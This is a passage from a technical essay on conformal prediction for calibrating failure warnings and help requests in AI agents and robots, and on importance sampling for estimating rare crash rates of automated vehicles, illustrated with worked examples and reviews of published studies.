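The invented agent succeeds on 99% of its tasks, so a tester who wants 95% coverage can get it by giving every task the set {"fine"}, which catches no failures. This happens even with the length model, whose probabilities are exactly right. The true outcome has a score of 0.0021 for ordinary tasks that succeed, 0.16 for long tasks that succeed and 0.84 for long tasks that fail. Ordinary successes make up 94.8% of all tasks, just short of 95%, so the threshold is 0.16 and every task gets the set {"fine"}.

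At a target of 99.5%, the threshold is 0.84 and the set for each long task contains both answers. At 90%, the threshold is 0.0021 and the set is empty, because neither answer fits well enough. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) refers a case to a person whenever its set does not contain exactly one answer. Under this rule, the agent would ask about the long tasks at targets of 90% and 99.5%, but not at 95%.

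Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov explain the poor coverage of rare classes with an identity. Overall coverage is an average weighted by class size, so

shortfall of the rare class = surplus of the common class × (common share / rare share).

At a base rate of 1%, there are 99 successes for every failure, so overall coverage can be 99% with 100% coverage of successes and none of failures. The researchers measured this effect on four sets of molecules with a target coverage of 90%, using a random forest and averaging over ten random splits. The last two columns of the table give results with a separate threshold for each class.

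| What the model predicts | Share in rarer class | Coverage of rarer class, one threshold | Coverage of rarer class, two thresholds | Average set size, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an enzyme | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23 |
| Entering the brain | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.26 |
| Triggering a stress response | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.49 |
| Toxicity in clinical trials | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 1.75 |

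Separate thresholds restore the coverage, but often by including both answers in the set. An average set size of 1.75 means that at least 75% of the sets contain both answers, so a person would have to examine most of the molecules.

Singh and colleagues found the same pattern in 3,150 runs on 15 datasets where the rarer class made up 0.17% to 30% of cases. Separate thresholds raised the rarer class's coverage by an average of 61.7 points. They also derived the break-even cost of human review, which is the saving from fewer errors divided by the share of cases referred. That calculation compares referral with a classifier that must decide every case itself. An agent with accurate probabilities can apply the rule for asking instead.

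### A threshold set by failures alone

Calibrating each class separately is called class-conditional, or Mondrian, conformal prediction. A warning system needs to calibrate only the failure class. Let g(x) be any score meant to be higher for riskier tasks. The tester collects n failed tasks, sorts their scores and sets the threshold at the jth lowest, where j is a(n + 1), rounded down. The agent warns whenever a task's score is at or above the threshold. If failures are exchangeable, a new failure scores below the threshold with probability at most j/(n + 1), so the expected recall is at least 1 − a.

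If a(n + 1) is less than 1, j is zero and the agent must warn about every task. A useful threshold therefore requires at least 1/a − 1 failures. At a base rate of 1%, a recall of 95% requires 19 failures, or about 1,900 labels. A recall of 99% requires 99 failures, or about 9,900 labels, which is nearly all the labels the invented agent has.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but a tester has only one. With 19 failures and a target of 95%, the threshold is the lowest of the failures' scores. If the failures are independent and no scores tie, the probability that the true recall is below t is t¹⁹. The recall is therefore below 95% about 38% of the time and below 89% about one time in ten. To be 95% sure of a recall of at least 95%, the tester needs 59 failures, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. At a 1% base rate, that takes about 5,900 labels.

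Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, argue that such assurance requires data from many more failures. They say the number grows with 1/a², and their formula gives about 600 here. That formula comes from a general inequality that is loose when the miss rate is small, so conformal prediction's advantage over ordinary statistical guarantees is smaller than they claim.

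Unreported failures harm conformal warnings less than they harm estimated probabilities. If users report a random fifth of failures, the reported ones are still a fair sample, and the invented agent's 100 failures yield 20 reports, just enough for a 95% target. The guarantee fails if reporting depends on the kind of task. If users reported only failures on long tasks, the tester would set the threshold for long tasks and miss the 20 failures on other tasks, so recall would be 80%.

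Successes wrongly labeled as failures lower the threshold. With correct labels and a target of 75%, an agent using the length model warns only about long tasks. The judge from the earlier example, with a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, flags 189 tasks as failures, but only about 76 of them are long. To catch 75% of the flagged tasks, the agent has to warn about ordinary tasks too, and it ends up warning about every task because the length model gives all ordinary tasks the same score.

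### The price in false alarms

The guarantee limits missed failures but not false alarms. With correct labels, a target of 95% would also make the length model warn about every task, because a fifth of the failures are on ordinary tasks. The total cost would be 10,000, compared with 900 at a target of 75%.

Luo and colleagues tested their warning system on recordings of real traffic and on simulated robot grasps. In the traffic test, a model predicted where nearby vehicles would go, and the score was the predicted distance to the nearest vehicle, adjusted for the direction of travel. A situation counted as unsafe if the true distance later fell below a limit. With 50 to 70 unsafe examples from the nuScenes driving dataset, the miss rate stayed within the theoretical bound and the false alarm rate was well below 1%.

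In the harder task of grasping, the score was a neural network's predicted probability that the robot would pick up an object. With the bound on the miss rate set to 5%, the system missed 5% of failed grasps and gave false alarms on 11% of successful ones. At 10%, it missed 10% and gave false alarms on 4%. When the researchers replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate still met the bound, but the system gave false alarms on 90% to 95% of successful grasps.

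For the invented agent, the looser 10% setting would have the lower total cost. At these rates, the 5% setting would lead to about 1,184 requests for help and five missed failures, for a total cost of 1,284. The 10% setting would lead to 486 requests and ten missed failures, for a total of 686. A tester who picks the 5% setting because 95% sounds safe may therefore nearly double the total cost.

A guaranteed recall of 95% also cannot replace the estimated risk in the rule for asking, because a warning does not give the probability that a task will fail. In the 5% case, only 95 of the 1,184 warnings, or 8%, would be about tasks that fail.

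With too few failures, even a perfect score cannot prevent false alarms. Luo and colleagues proved this for warning systems that depend only on how a new score ranks among the scores of T known failures. If such a system guarantees a miss rate of at most a, its false alarm rate is at least 1 − (T + 1)a. With nine known failures and a guaranteed miss rate of at most 5%, it must give false alarms on at least half of all successes.

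The guarantee doesn't depend on the base rate of failure, because the threshold uses only failures. A tester can therefore seek out risky tasks to collect failures faster, as long as the failures found are typical of those that occur in use. In one test, Luo and colleagues varied the share of unsafe examples by deleting safe ones, and the results hardly changed.

### Steps that depend on one another

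An agent's successive steps are not exchangeable. For example, a car that is too close to a truck now will probably still be too close a moment later. Luo and colleagues therefore took one trajectory at random from each recorded scene. A new situation can then be exchangeable with the calibration data even if it is closely related to the situations around it. The miss rate holds for each unsafe situation taken alone, but the misses may cluster. They consider this acceptable for a single driver, who will rarely meet more than one such situation, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet.

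They argue that misses were not highly correlated in practice, because the variance of the miss rate between random splits of the data was below 0.003. This is weak evidence. At the 4% setting, the variance was 0.0019, which is a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points and larger than the miss rate itself. The test data also contained one trajectory per scene, so the experiment could not show whether misses within a scene are correlated.

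Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, extend the guarantee to whole episodes. A person watches a robot's runs and stops any that become unsafe. Each unsafe run contributes one state, the one in which the person stopped it. The method then marks a region around these states:

C = all states within distance r of a recorded unsafe state.

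To choose r, the researchers measure the distance from each unsafe state to its nearest unsafe neighbor and take the kth smallest, as in split conformal prediction. They prove that the guarantee holds even though the same states define the region and set its size, so no failures need to be set aside, which matters when there are only 25 of them. An improved version subtracts the distance to the nearest safe state, which reduces false alarms.

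The guarantee extends to whole episodes. The final states of different unsafe runs are independent, so a new unsafe run ends inside the alarm region with probability at least 1 − a. An unsafe run can pass without an alarm only if it ends outside that region, so the probability of a missed run is at most a, however strongly the run's steps depend on one another.

This counts an alarm in the final state as a success, even though it may then be too late to act. Feldman and colleagues suggest stopping runs early, or marking a state several steps before the failure. False alarms also accumulate over an episode. If each step of a safe run had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of safe 100-step runs would contain at least one.

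In one experiment, an annotator watched 200 simulated videos of a small drone flying toward a gate and stopped the 45 in which the drone seemed likely to miss. The researchers repeatedly fitted the warning system to 30 unsafe and 100 safe runs and tested it on the rest. The average share of unsafe runs it failed to flag stayed below the chosen level. In a second simulation, with obstacles, they compared their method with standard classifiers using 25 unsafe runs. A random forest that gave both classes equal weight did about as well as their method, and the other classifiers did worse.

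The system also displays a conformal p-value between 0 and 1 for each state. A value of 0.3 means roughly 30% of the recorded failures are at least as far from their nearest unsafe neighbor as this state is. It does not mean a 30% risk of failure, so a user should not compare it with a threshold such as 5%.

### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies prediction sets to a robot that uses a language model to choose its next action. For example, someone might tell the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The method, KnowNo, has the language model write four possible actions and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". It labels each option with a letter and computes the scores from the model's probabilities for the five letters. If the prediction set contains one action, the robot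 carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose from the set.

Every task needs a series of correct actions, so the researchers calibrate on whole tasks. The score for a task comes from the step where the model gave the correct action its lowest probability. If that step passes the threshold, all the others do too, and the robot can apply the same threshold at each step without knowing the later steps. For the calibration tasks, the researchers assume that all earlier actions were correct, which is reasonable if a person corrects the robot whenever it asks for help.

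Ren and colleagues also account for the chance that a single calibration set is unrepresentative. They use 400 scenarios and calibrate to a stricter level than they promise. For example, to promise 85% success with 99% confidence, they must calibrate for about 89%. Labeling the scenarios took about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

The table gives results with real robots. A plan succeeds if the chosen actions are right, and a task succeeds if the robot also carries them out.

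| Task | Target | Plans right without help | Plans right with help | Tasks completed with help | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | 75% | 41% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Kitchen chores | 85% | 62% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |

The method met its targets for planning, but its guarantee does not cover dropped objects or mistakes by the person helping. In the sorting task, the robot asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. It asked in every trial when it used a simpler method, which added up the model's probabilities and was tuned to match the first method's planning success in simulation.

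The guarantee also doesn't depend on which language model chooses the actions. With GPT-3.5, which favored some letters over others, plans for the kitchen chores were still right 87% of the time, but the robot asked for help in 86% of tasks.

These robots often chose the wrong action when working alone, so they had to ask for help to meet their targets. The hypothetical agent already succeeds at 99% of its tasks, so it meets a 95% target without asking. It would have to ask to meet a 99.9% target, but calibrating for that target would require at least 999 tasks.

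An agent's stated confidence can also serve as the score for a failure warning. Overconfidence alone does no harm, because calibration uses only the order of the scores. But if the agent states 99% confidence on every task, every task has the same score, and a threshold that catches one failure makes the agent ask about every task.

### Calibrating on successes

When a tester has fewer than 19 examples of failure, they can calibrate on successes instead. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) do this in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* for robot arms that learn from human demonstrations. Their detector, FAIL-Detect, gives high scores to situations unlike those in successful runs. Its most consistent score comes from a network that converts familiar observations into standard random noise and tends to convert unfamiliar ones into values far from zero.

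The threshold varies during a run, because a normal score while reaching for an object may be abnormal while lifting it. The researchers set it so that the scores of a new successful run stay below it throughout with probability at least 1 − a. This limits false alarms but not missed failures, the opposite of Luo and colleagues' guarantee. For the invented agent, a 5% false alarm rate would mean 495 false alarms, and the detector might still miss all 100 failures.

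Xu and colleagues tested nine scores on four simulated tasks and eight of them on two real tasks, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. The ninth was too slow to compute while the robot worked. With the best score in each setting, the average of recall and the share of successes correctly passed was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. A tester who had to choose a score in advance should expect less. If the false alarm rate were 5%, an average of 76% would mean a recall of 57%.

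Changed conditions led to many false alarms. The researchers crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or replaced the cleaning towel with a green one. Most detectors did worse with thresholds from normal conditions, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Many of these runs were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. Thresholds from successful runs under the new conditions worked better, but someone has to collect those runs first. In simulation, raising the camera by 10 cm during a run caused no such problem.

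The method also assumes that failure looks unfamiliar. The invented agent completes 420 long tasks, so long tasks look familiar, and a detector of unfamiliar situations may not warn about them even though 16% of them fail.

### Failures that change after calibration

A threshold calibrated on failures stays valid only while new failures resemble the old ones. Feldman and colleagues give a bound on the loss. Let d be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of failures, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. With N calibration failures,

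recall ≥ 1 − a − (N / (N + 1)) × (2d − d²).

They tested this with a simulated drone that could hit obstacles in either half of a room. When a quarter of the 25 calibration failures came from the upper half, the miss rate stayed near the 5% target however the mix of collisions changed. When none did, the miss rate rose sharply as upper collisions became more common. The bound can be very cautious. For example, if the upper half's share of collisions rises from 25% to 50%, d is at most 0.25 and the bound allows a miss rate of 47%, far above what the experiment found. The bound is most useful for warning about kinds of failure missing from the calibration set.

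Acting on the warnings can change which failures occur. In another simulation, the drone collided in 52% of runs. When the researchers made it plan routes that avoided the region marked as unsafe, it still collided in 32% of runs, often at the corners of obstacles. Because the drone was avoiding that region, the remaining collisions tended to happen outside it, where the old calibration gave no protection.

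Their own solution runs the original policy unchanged until the first warning, then steers the drone toward a past safe run. The warnings stay calibrated because nothing changes before the first one. Collisions fell to 14%. With the 10% miss rate used for calibration, they would have fallen to roughly 5% if every warning had led to a rescue.

Each time an agent is updated to learn from its mistakes, the tester needs failures from the new version. If retraining halves the hypothetical agent's failure rate, collecting 19 failures takes about 3,800 tasks instead of 1,900.

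The labelers may also change or disagree about what is unsafe. Feldman and colleagues suggest building a separate region from each person's labels and checking whether it contains the expected share of the other person's unsafe states. If it does, the tester can pool the labels. Otherwise, the agent can warn about any state in either region, which respects both people's standards but causes more alarms.

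### Kinds of failure with few or no examples

A system with 95% recall over all failures can still miss every failure of one kind, if that kind makes up less than 5% of the total. A separate threshold for each kind would fix this, but each threshold needs 19 failures of that kind. If a kind occurs once in 10,000 tasks, collecting 19 failures takes about 190,000 tasks.

Clustered conformal prediction needs less data because it pools classes with similar score distributions. It assumes that the classes in a cluster are alike, and it needs some examples of each class to judge this. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, explain that the clustered method gives a class with no calibration examples the threshold shared by all classes, while ordinary class-conditional prediction gives it an infinite threshold, so every prediction set includes it.

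Their own method predicts the missing threshold from the classifier's weights. Classes with similar weights are easily confused, so they tend to need looser thresholds. The method learns this relationship from classes that have calibration data, applies a reduced version of it to the others, and adjusts all thresholds together to restore average coverage.

They tested the new method on ImageNet, a set of pictures in 1,000 classes, after removing all calibration examples for 300 of them. Among those 300 classes, the lowest coverage rose by 5.8 percentage points (interval 0.6 to 11.0), while the average size of the prediction sets stayed the same. This was 42% of the improvement possible with access to the test labels. None of the eight other methods had a clear effect. On a dataset of animals and plants with many rare classes, the new method did not help either.

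The classifier had trained on all these classes, so the method does not help with a kind of failure nobody has seen. Its guarantee is still for average coverage. Octadion and colleagues found that with fewer than about 35 test examples per class, an experiment cannot show an improvement in the lowest coverage even when there is one. If a kind of failure occurs once in 1,000 tasks, collecting 35 examples takes about 35,000 tasks.

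Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, guarantee the unweighted average of the classes' coverages. They weight the calibration scores so that each class counts equally, and raise the coverage target by the largest ratio of a class's weight to its number of examples. With two classes, "fine" and "failure", each has a weight of one half, so a 95% target needs at least ten failures instead of 19. But coverage may then be as low as 90% for failures if it is 100% for successes. If there are no failures, their class's weight exceeds the permitted error and every prediction set contains both answers.

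Other researchers change the scores or the model. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (Liu, Huang and Ong, 2025) penalizes common classes when they rank low among the model's guesses, which leaves more room in the prediction sets for rare ones. On one version of ImageNet with uneven classes, this cut the coverage gap between common and rare classes from 2.18 to 1.11 points, but the guarantee still holds only on average over all cases. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (Marani, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) trains the classifier with a separate penalty on set size for each class, because separate thresholds alone often give rare classes very large sets.

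### Relaxing the assumption of exchangeability

Several methods use information about how conditions have changed instead of assuming exchangeability. Weighted conformal prediction counts each calibration case in proportion to its importance weight, which the tester must know or estimate. If the new case's share of the total weight, including its own, exceeds a, the threshold becomes infinite. With 19 failures of weight 1 and a target of 95%, a task of weight 2 has 2/21, or 9.5%, of the total, which exceeds the 5% limit, so the agent has to ask. When failures are this scarce, the agent would ask about any kind of task that had become more common since calibration. A related method corrects for changes in how common each class is, but a threshold based only on failures doesn't need that correction.

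Online conformal methods need no weights, but they do need feedback after each prediction. A typical rule updates the error setting aₜ by

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(a − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 if the system missed the latest failure and 0 if it caught it, and γ controls the speed of adjustment. A miss lowers the setting and makes the agent more cautious. Over a long period, the miss rate approaches a even if conditions keep changing, but it can be much higher for a while. The invented agent would get only about one update per 100 tasks. If users didn't report the missed failures, the rule would see mostly successful catches and make the agent less cautious.

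Conformal risk control still assumes exchangeability but, as Singh and colleagues note, bounds a loss that the user specifies instead of the miss rate. If B is the largest possible loss on one task, the tester picks the least cautious threshold for which

(total loss on n calibration tasks + B) / (n + 1) ≤ the permitted average loss.

Suppose the invented agent's tester permits an average loss from failures of 0.05 per task. If the agent asks only about long tasks, the other 20 failures add up to a loss of 400 over 10,000 tasks. The formula gives 420/10,001, or 0.042, so this threshold is acceptable, whereas never asking would give 0.20. To meet this limit, a tester needs at least 399 labels, counting both successes and failures, even if none of them is a failure.

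This guarantee, however, depends on the base rate of failures. If failures became twice as common, the average loss could double, while a threshold calibrated on failures alone would keep its recall. The method also requires that the loss never rise as the agent becomes more cautious. The loss from failures meets this condition, but the total loss does not, because it also includes a penalty for asking.

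## Importance sampling in the validation of automated vehicles

A conformal threshold can ensure that an agent catches most of its failures, but it does not show how often the agent fails. The maker of a self-driving car should also know that rate before the car carries passengers. Crashes are too rare to count in ordinary tests, so engineers use importance sampling, which means testing the car mainly in dangerous situations and then correcting the estimated crash rate for how rare those situations are.

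### Why plain testing takes too long

Suppose a car crashes on a share μ of trips, and a tester simulates N trips drawn at random from normal traffic. This is Monte Carlo sampling, the plainest kind of test. For a standard error equal to a fraction ε of μ, the tester needs

N = (1 − μ) / (με²).

If one trip in a million ends in a crash and the tester wants a standard error of 10% of that rate, the number of trips N must be about 100 million. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a one-in-a-billion event, for which N would be about 100 billion.

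Tests on real roads are slower still. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, note that American drivers have a police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles and a fatal one about every 100 million. Google's self-driving cars had covered 1.9 million miles by then. Human drivers would have had about four reported crashes over that distance, but only a 2% chance of a fatal one. Google and Tesla also kept updating their software, so the newest versions had driven far fewer miles than the totals. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated, in effect using the rule of three, that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

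Simulation is cheaper, but it too can miss the rare failures of a good driving system. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 2,000 random simulations of a commercial self-driving truck as another vehicle cut in front of it. The simulations took 26 hours and produced no collisions, which is still compatible with a collision rate of up to 0.15%.

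### Testing where failures are likely

Let p(x) be the probability of case x in real use, and let f(x) be 1 if the car fails in that case and 0 if it does not. The failure rate is the sum of p(x)f(x) over all cases. Multiplying and dividing each term by another probability q(x) changes nothing:

μ = sum of q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x).

The tester can therefore draw cases from q, the proposal distribution, and multiply each result by its importance weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). With N cases, the estimate is

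estimate of μ = (1/N) × sum of w(xᵢ)f(xᵢ).

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions of the test, provided q gives some probability to every failure that can occur in real use. Its variance is

(1/N) × (sum over failures of p(x)²/q(x) − μ²).

A failure that is common in use but rare under the proposal makes p²/q large, and a few such failures can dominate the variance. The ideal proposal draws only failures, each in proportion to how often it occurs in use, so q(x) = p(x)f(x)/μ. Every weight then equals μ, so the variance is zero and one test gives μ exactly. A tester can't build this proposal without already knowing μ, but should try to approximate it.

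### The gain for the invented agent

A plain test of 1,000 of the invented agent's tasks finds about ten failures and has a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. Suppose the tester instead runs 500 long tasks and 500 others. Long tasks make up 5% of real use but 50% of the test, so each has a weight of 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. Each of the others has a weight of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. On average the test finds 80 failures among the long tasks and 1.05 among the others, so the estimated failure rate is (80 × 0.1 + 1.05 × 1.9)/1,000, or about 1%. The standard error falls to 0.21 points, so the variance is a little less than half that of the plain test.

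This reduction in variance is modest, given that the sample contains eight times as many failures. Most of the remaining variance comes from the ordinary tasks, among which the sample contains only about one failure on average. The estimate is about 0.8% if there are no such failures, which happens 35% of the time, and about 1.2% if there are two. The best split, with 31% long tasks, would reduce the variance by 60%.

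The effective sample size expresses the loss from unequal weights:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For the 81 failures, the formula gives about 22, which means they provide as much information as 22 failures from a plain test, which would have found ten. Only the weights of the failures matter when estimating a failure rate, so it is misleading to apply the formula to all 1,000 tasks. That gives 552, which wrongly suggests that the tester lost precision.

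Suppose the tester runs 1,000 tasks, all of them long. Each has a weight of 0.05, and 160 fail, so the estimated failure rate is 0.8%. The 95% interval runs from 0.69% to 0.91% and excludes the true rate of 1%. All 160 failures have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 160, the highest of any test here. The tester cannot tell from these results that a fifth of the failures are missing. The weights of all the tests should average 1 but average 0.05. However, a low average does not reliably indicate a problem, because the average would be only 0.01 under the ideal proposal.

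### Fitting a proposal to near misses

Driving situations don't divide into two kinds of task, one of them dangerous. Huang and colleagues started from data that 98 cars in Michigan recorded over more than two million miles, including 403,581 lane changes. They used speed, distance and time to collision to describe how a driver cuts in ahead of the automated car. A single standard curve fits the many harmless lane changes well but the few dangerous ones badly. Their piecewise mixture therefore divides the range of values into segments and fits a separate curve to each, including the dangerous end.

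They then shifted this model toward crashes with the cross-entropy method, which works as follows:

1. Draw cases from the current proposal and simulate them.
2. Rank them by how close they came to failure, and treat the worst tenth, for example, as failures. Once a tenth of the cases really fail, use the real failures.
3. Adjust the proposal to make those cases as likely as possible, counting each according to its importance weight.
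4. Repeat until the proposal settles.

To get the near misses for the second step, Huang and colleagues counted a run as a crash if the distance or the time to collision fell below some margin, and reduced the margin each round. They estimated a crash probability of 0.74 per million lane changes. Getting an 80% interval within 20% of the estimate took 7,840 simulations on average, compared with 12,320 for a proposal with single curves and about 55 million for plain sampling. This is a 7,000-fold speed-up over plain sampling, or about 1,700-fold if the 24,000 simulations used to find the proposal are included.

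The cross-entropy method brings the proposal as close as it can to the ideal one, but this does not necessarily minimize the variance. If the tester of the invented agent can adjust only the share of long tasks, the method sets it to 80%, because 80% of failures occur there. The variance is then exactly the same as in a plain test, because most long tasks still succeed and there are too few ordinary tasks, each of which has a weight of 4.75. The method works much better for vehicles because the other driver's behavior largely determines whether the car crashes.

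A fitted curve also explains little about why the crashes happen. In *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) used a model of the human driver as the proposal distribution. The modelled driver gives some weight to the gap, the time to collision and making progress, and may even act against one of these aims. This gives eight driving styles, such as cutting in fast and close. A search finds the style most likely to cause a crash and then tunes it. On cut-ins from the same Michigan data, they report a speed-up of about 10,000 times over plain sampling and 33% over the cross-entropy method.

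### Proposals that react to the situation

A lane change needs only a few numbers, but a longer drive has a new disturbance at every step, such as a pedestrian's movement or a sensor error. One proposal for the whole sequence would have hundreds of dimensions. Corso and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train a proposal that chooses each disturbance after seeing the current state. The weight of a run is then a product:

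w = product over steps of (natural probability of the disturbance / its probability under the proposal).

Errors in this product compound quickly. A ratio of 2 at each of 20 steps makes a weight of about a million.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reduces this problem by keeping a pool of failing and nearly failing runs. Each round, the method draws new runs from the proposal, which is a neural network. A new run with weight w′ replaces an old run with weight w with probability min(1, w′/w). The weights include a smooth factor for closeness to failure, so near misses also receive some weight. The proposal is then trained to imitate the pool.

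They tested the method on four simulated systems, with 50,000 runs per estimate and ten estimates for each. The table gives the average absolute error as a percentage of the true rate. The learned proposal is the earlier one by Corso and colleagues.

| System | Failures per million runs | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | Learned proposal | Pool method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 20 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
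| Car approaching a pedestrian | 59 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 22 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| Fighter jet avoiding the ground | 66 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The pool method was the most accurate on all four. For the pendulum, plain sampling would need about five million runs for a standard error of 10%. The "true" rates are themselves estimates from ten million plain runs, which for the pendulum contain only about 200 failures, so they are uncertain by 4% to 7%. Errors of 6% to 9% are therefore close to the smallest that this experiment could detect. (Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford co-wrote this paper, the earlier one with Corso, the truck study and the runway study below, so they are not independent of one another.)

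Training such a proposal is difficult because nearly every step of normal driving is uneventful and gives a learning algorithm no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with dense reinforcement learning, which concentrates training on the critical steps. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) extends the idea by concentrating on critical situations where the vehicle under test behaves differently from the simple vehicle models used to prepare the tests.

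### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Multilevel splitting, or subset simulation, estimates the probability of a rare event without importance weights. It breaks the event into a series of more likely steps, such as coming within ten meters of another car, then within five meters given that the car has come within ten, and so on to a crash. The failure rate is the product of these conditional probabilities, so six levels with a probability of 10% each give a rate of one in a million. If the runs at each level were independent, about 5,400 per level, or 32,400 in all, would be enough for a standard error of 10% of the failure rate. Direct simulation would need about 100 million.

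In practice, the tester gets the runs for each level by making small random changes to the worst runs of the level before. These runs resemble one another, so the estimate is less precise than this calculation implies. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of industrial testing, reports that practitioners said they already use techniques of this kind and named scenarios with many variables as the main difficulty.

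### Replacing the simulator with a model of it

When each simulation is slow, a tester can fit a fast surrogate model to a few hundred runs and use it to estimate the failure rate. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction for each case along with its uncertainty. Each round adds three runs: one where the surrogate is most uncertain, one on the predicted edge of a failure region, and one drawn at random from the predicted failures. Finally, the tester evaluates the surrogate on a fine grid of cases and adds up the natural probabilities of the cases the surrogate predicts will fail.

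They applied this to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. A flight simulator produced the images, and the search varied the angle of approach and the distance. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 runs, and the estimated failure rate in normal use was 0.58%. Plain sampling would have found about six failures in 999 runs. Nobody knows the true rate, but on three artificial problems with known answers, the error after 999 runs was below 1%. The developers were using the method to supplement the aircraft's certification with the US aviation authority.

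The estimate depends on the quality of the surrogate, since any failure region the surrogate misses adds nothing to the total. The grid also limits the method to a few inputs. At 500 values per input, it has 250,000 points for two inputs and would have about 16 quadrillion for six. Moss and colleagues suggest more adaptive proposals for such cases.

A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that seeking as many failures as possible can give a poor estimate of the failure rate. It used 90 runs on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions. Drawing every run from the predicted failures produced failures in 71% of runs but an average error of 22% in the estimated failure rate. Choosing only the most uncertain cases produced failures in 4% of runs and an error of 4.4%. Combining all three rules gave an error of 3.6%.

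### A search for collisions in a commercial truck

Warner and colleagues used two methods to search for failures of the self-driving truck that had none in 2,000 plain runs. Both methods add errors to the truck's estimate of the nearest vehicle's position. Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary, rewarding it for causing collisions and for choosing errors that are likely to occur. Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of runs.

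After training, AST caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs and DiFS in about 3%. Both methods choose errors that favor collisions, so neither figure is a collision rate. The errors AST chose were far less likely than those DiFS chose, and AST's collisions all followed much the same pattern. DiFS found more varied collisions, with errors about as likely as those in plain sampling. Each DiFS collision cost about 52 cents of computing, compared with 2 cents for AST. In four of the nine DiFS collisions, the truck could not have braked in time, so only five were failures of the planning software.

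These methods had previously worked mostly on simple driving models. One such model, the Intelligent Driver Model, collided in 40.1% of plain runs in the same study, so finding its failures was weak evidence that the methods would work on a commercial system. Warner and colleagues describe random simulation as one layer of a wider safety process and offer the searches as an addition to it. Developers can use the searches to find and fix faults, but to estimate the collision rate they would also need importance weights and a proposal distribution that covers every kind of collision.

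### Failures that the proposal misses

The pendulum experiment contains a real example of the error made by the invented agent's tester, who ran only long tasks. The pendulum can fall to the left or right, but the cross-entropy proposal pushed it in only one direction. The resulting estimates were 54% too low on average, with a spread of only 5 points, so repeating the test would have made the tester more confident of the wrong answer. In the aircraft test, the cross-entropy proposal favored intruders approaching from below.

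Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, proved that importance sampling can underestimate a failure rate while appearing accurate. Their theorem applies, for example, to a car that leaves its lane if a gust pushes it by at least four standard deviations to either side. This happens on 63 trips in a million, half of them to each side. If a tester knows only about gusts to the left and centers the proposal distribution four standard deviations to the left, the estimate settles near 32 in a million, and its apparent error shrinks as the tester adds runs.

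The estimate is still unbiased. The proposal draws a dangerous gust to the right less than once in a million billion runs, but such a gust would have a weight of tens of billions, enough to correct the average over infinitely many tests. A single test will almost certainly include no such gust, so the lack of bias doesn't make its estimate reliable.

One precaution is defensive importance sampling, which draws part of the sample from normal use. If half the tests come from normal use, no weight can exceed 2. The tester who suspects only long tasks could run 500 long tasks and 500 tasks drawn at random from normal use. Each long task then has a weight of 0.095 and every other task has a weight of 2, and the variance is still less than half that of a plain test. Limiting the weights also makes formal guarantees easier to prove. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial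 Sets* (2026) uses inequalities for weighted averages to give guarantees for importance sampling that hold for finite samples.

This precaution is much weaker for very rare failures. If the missed kind of crash occurs once in a million trips, 10,000 normal trips have only a 1% chance of including one. In the other 99% of cases, the tester gets a stable estimate that still leaves the crash out.

### When the traffic model is wrong

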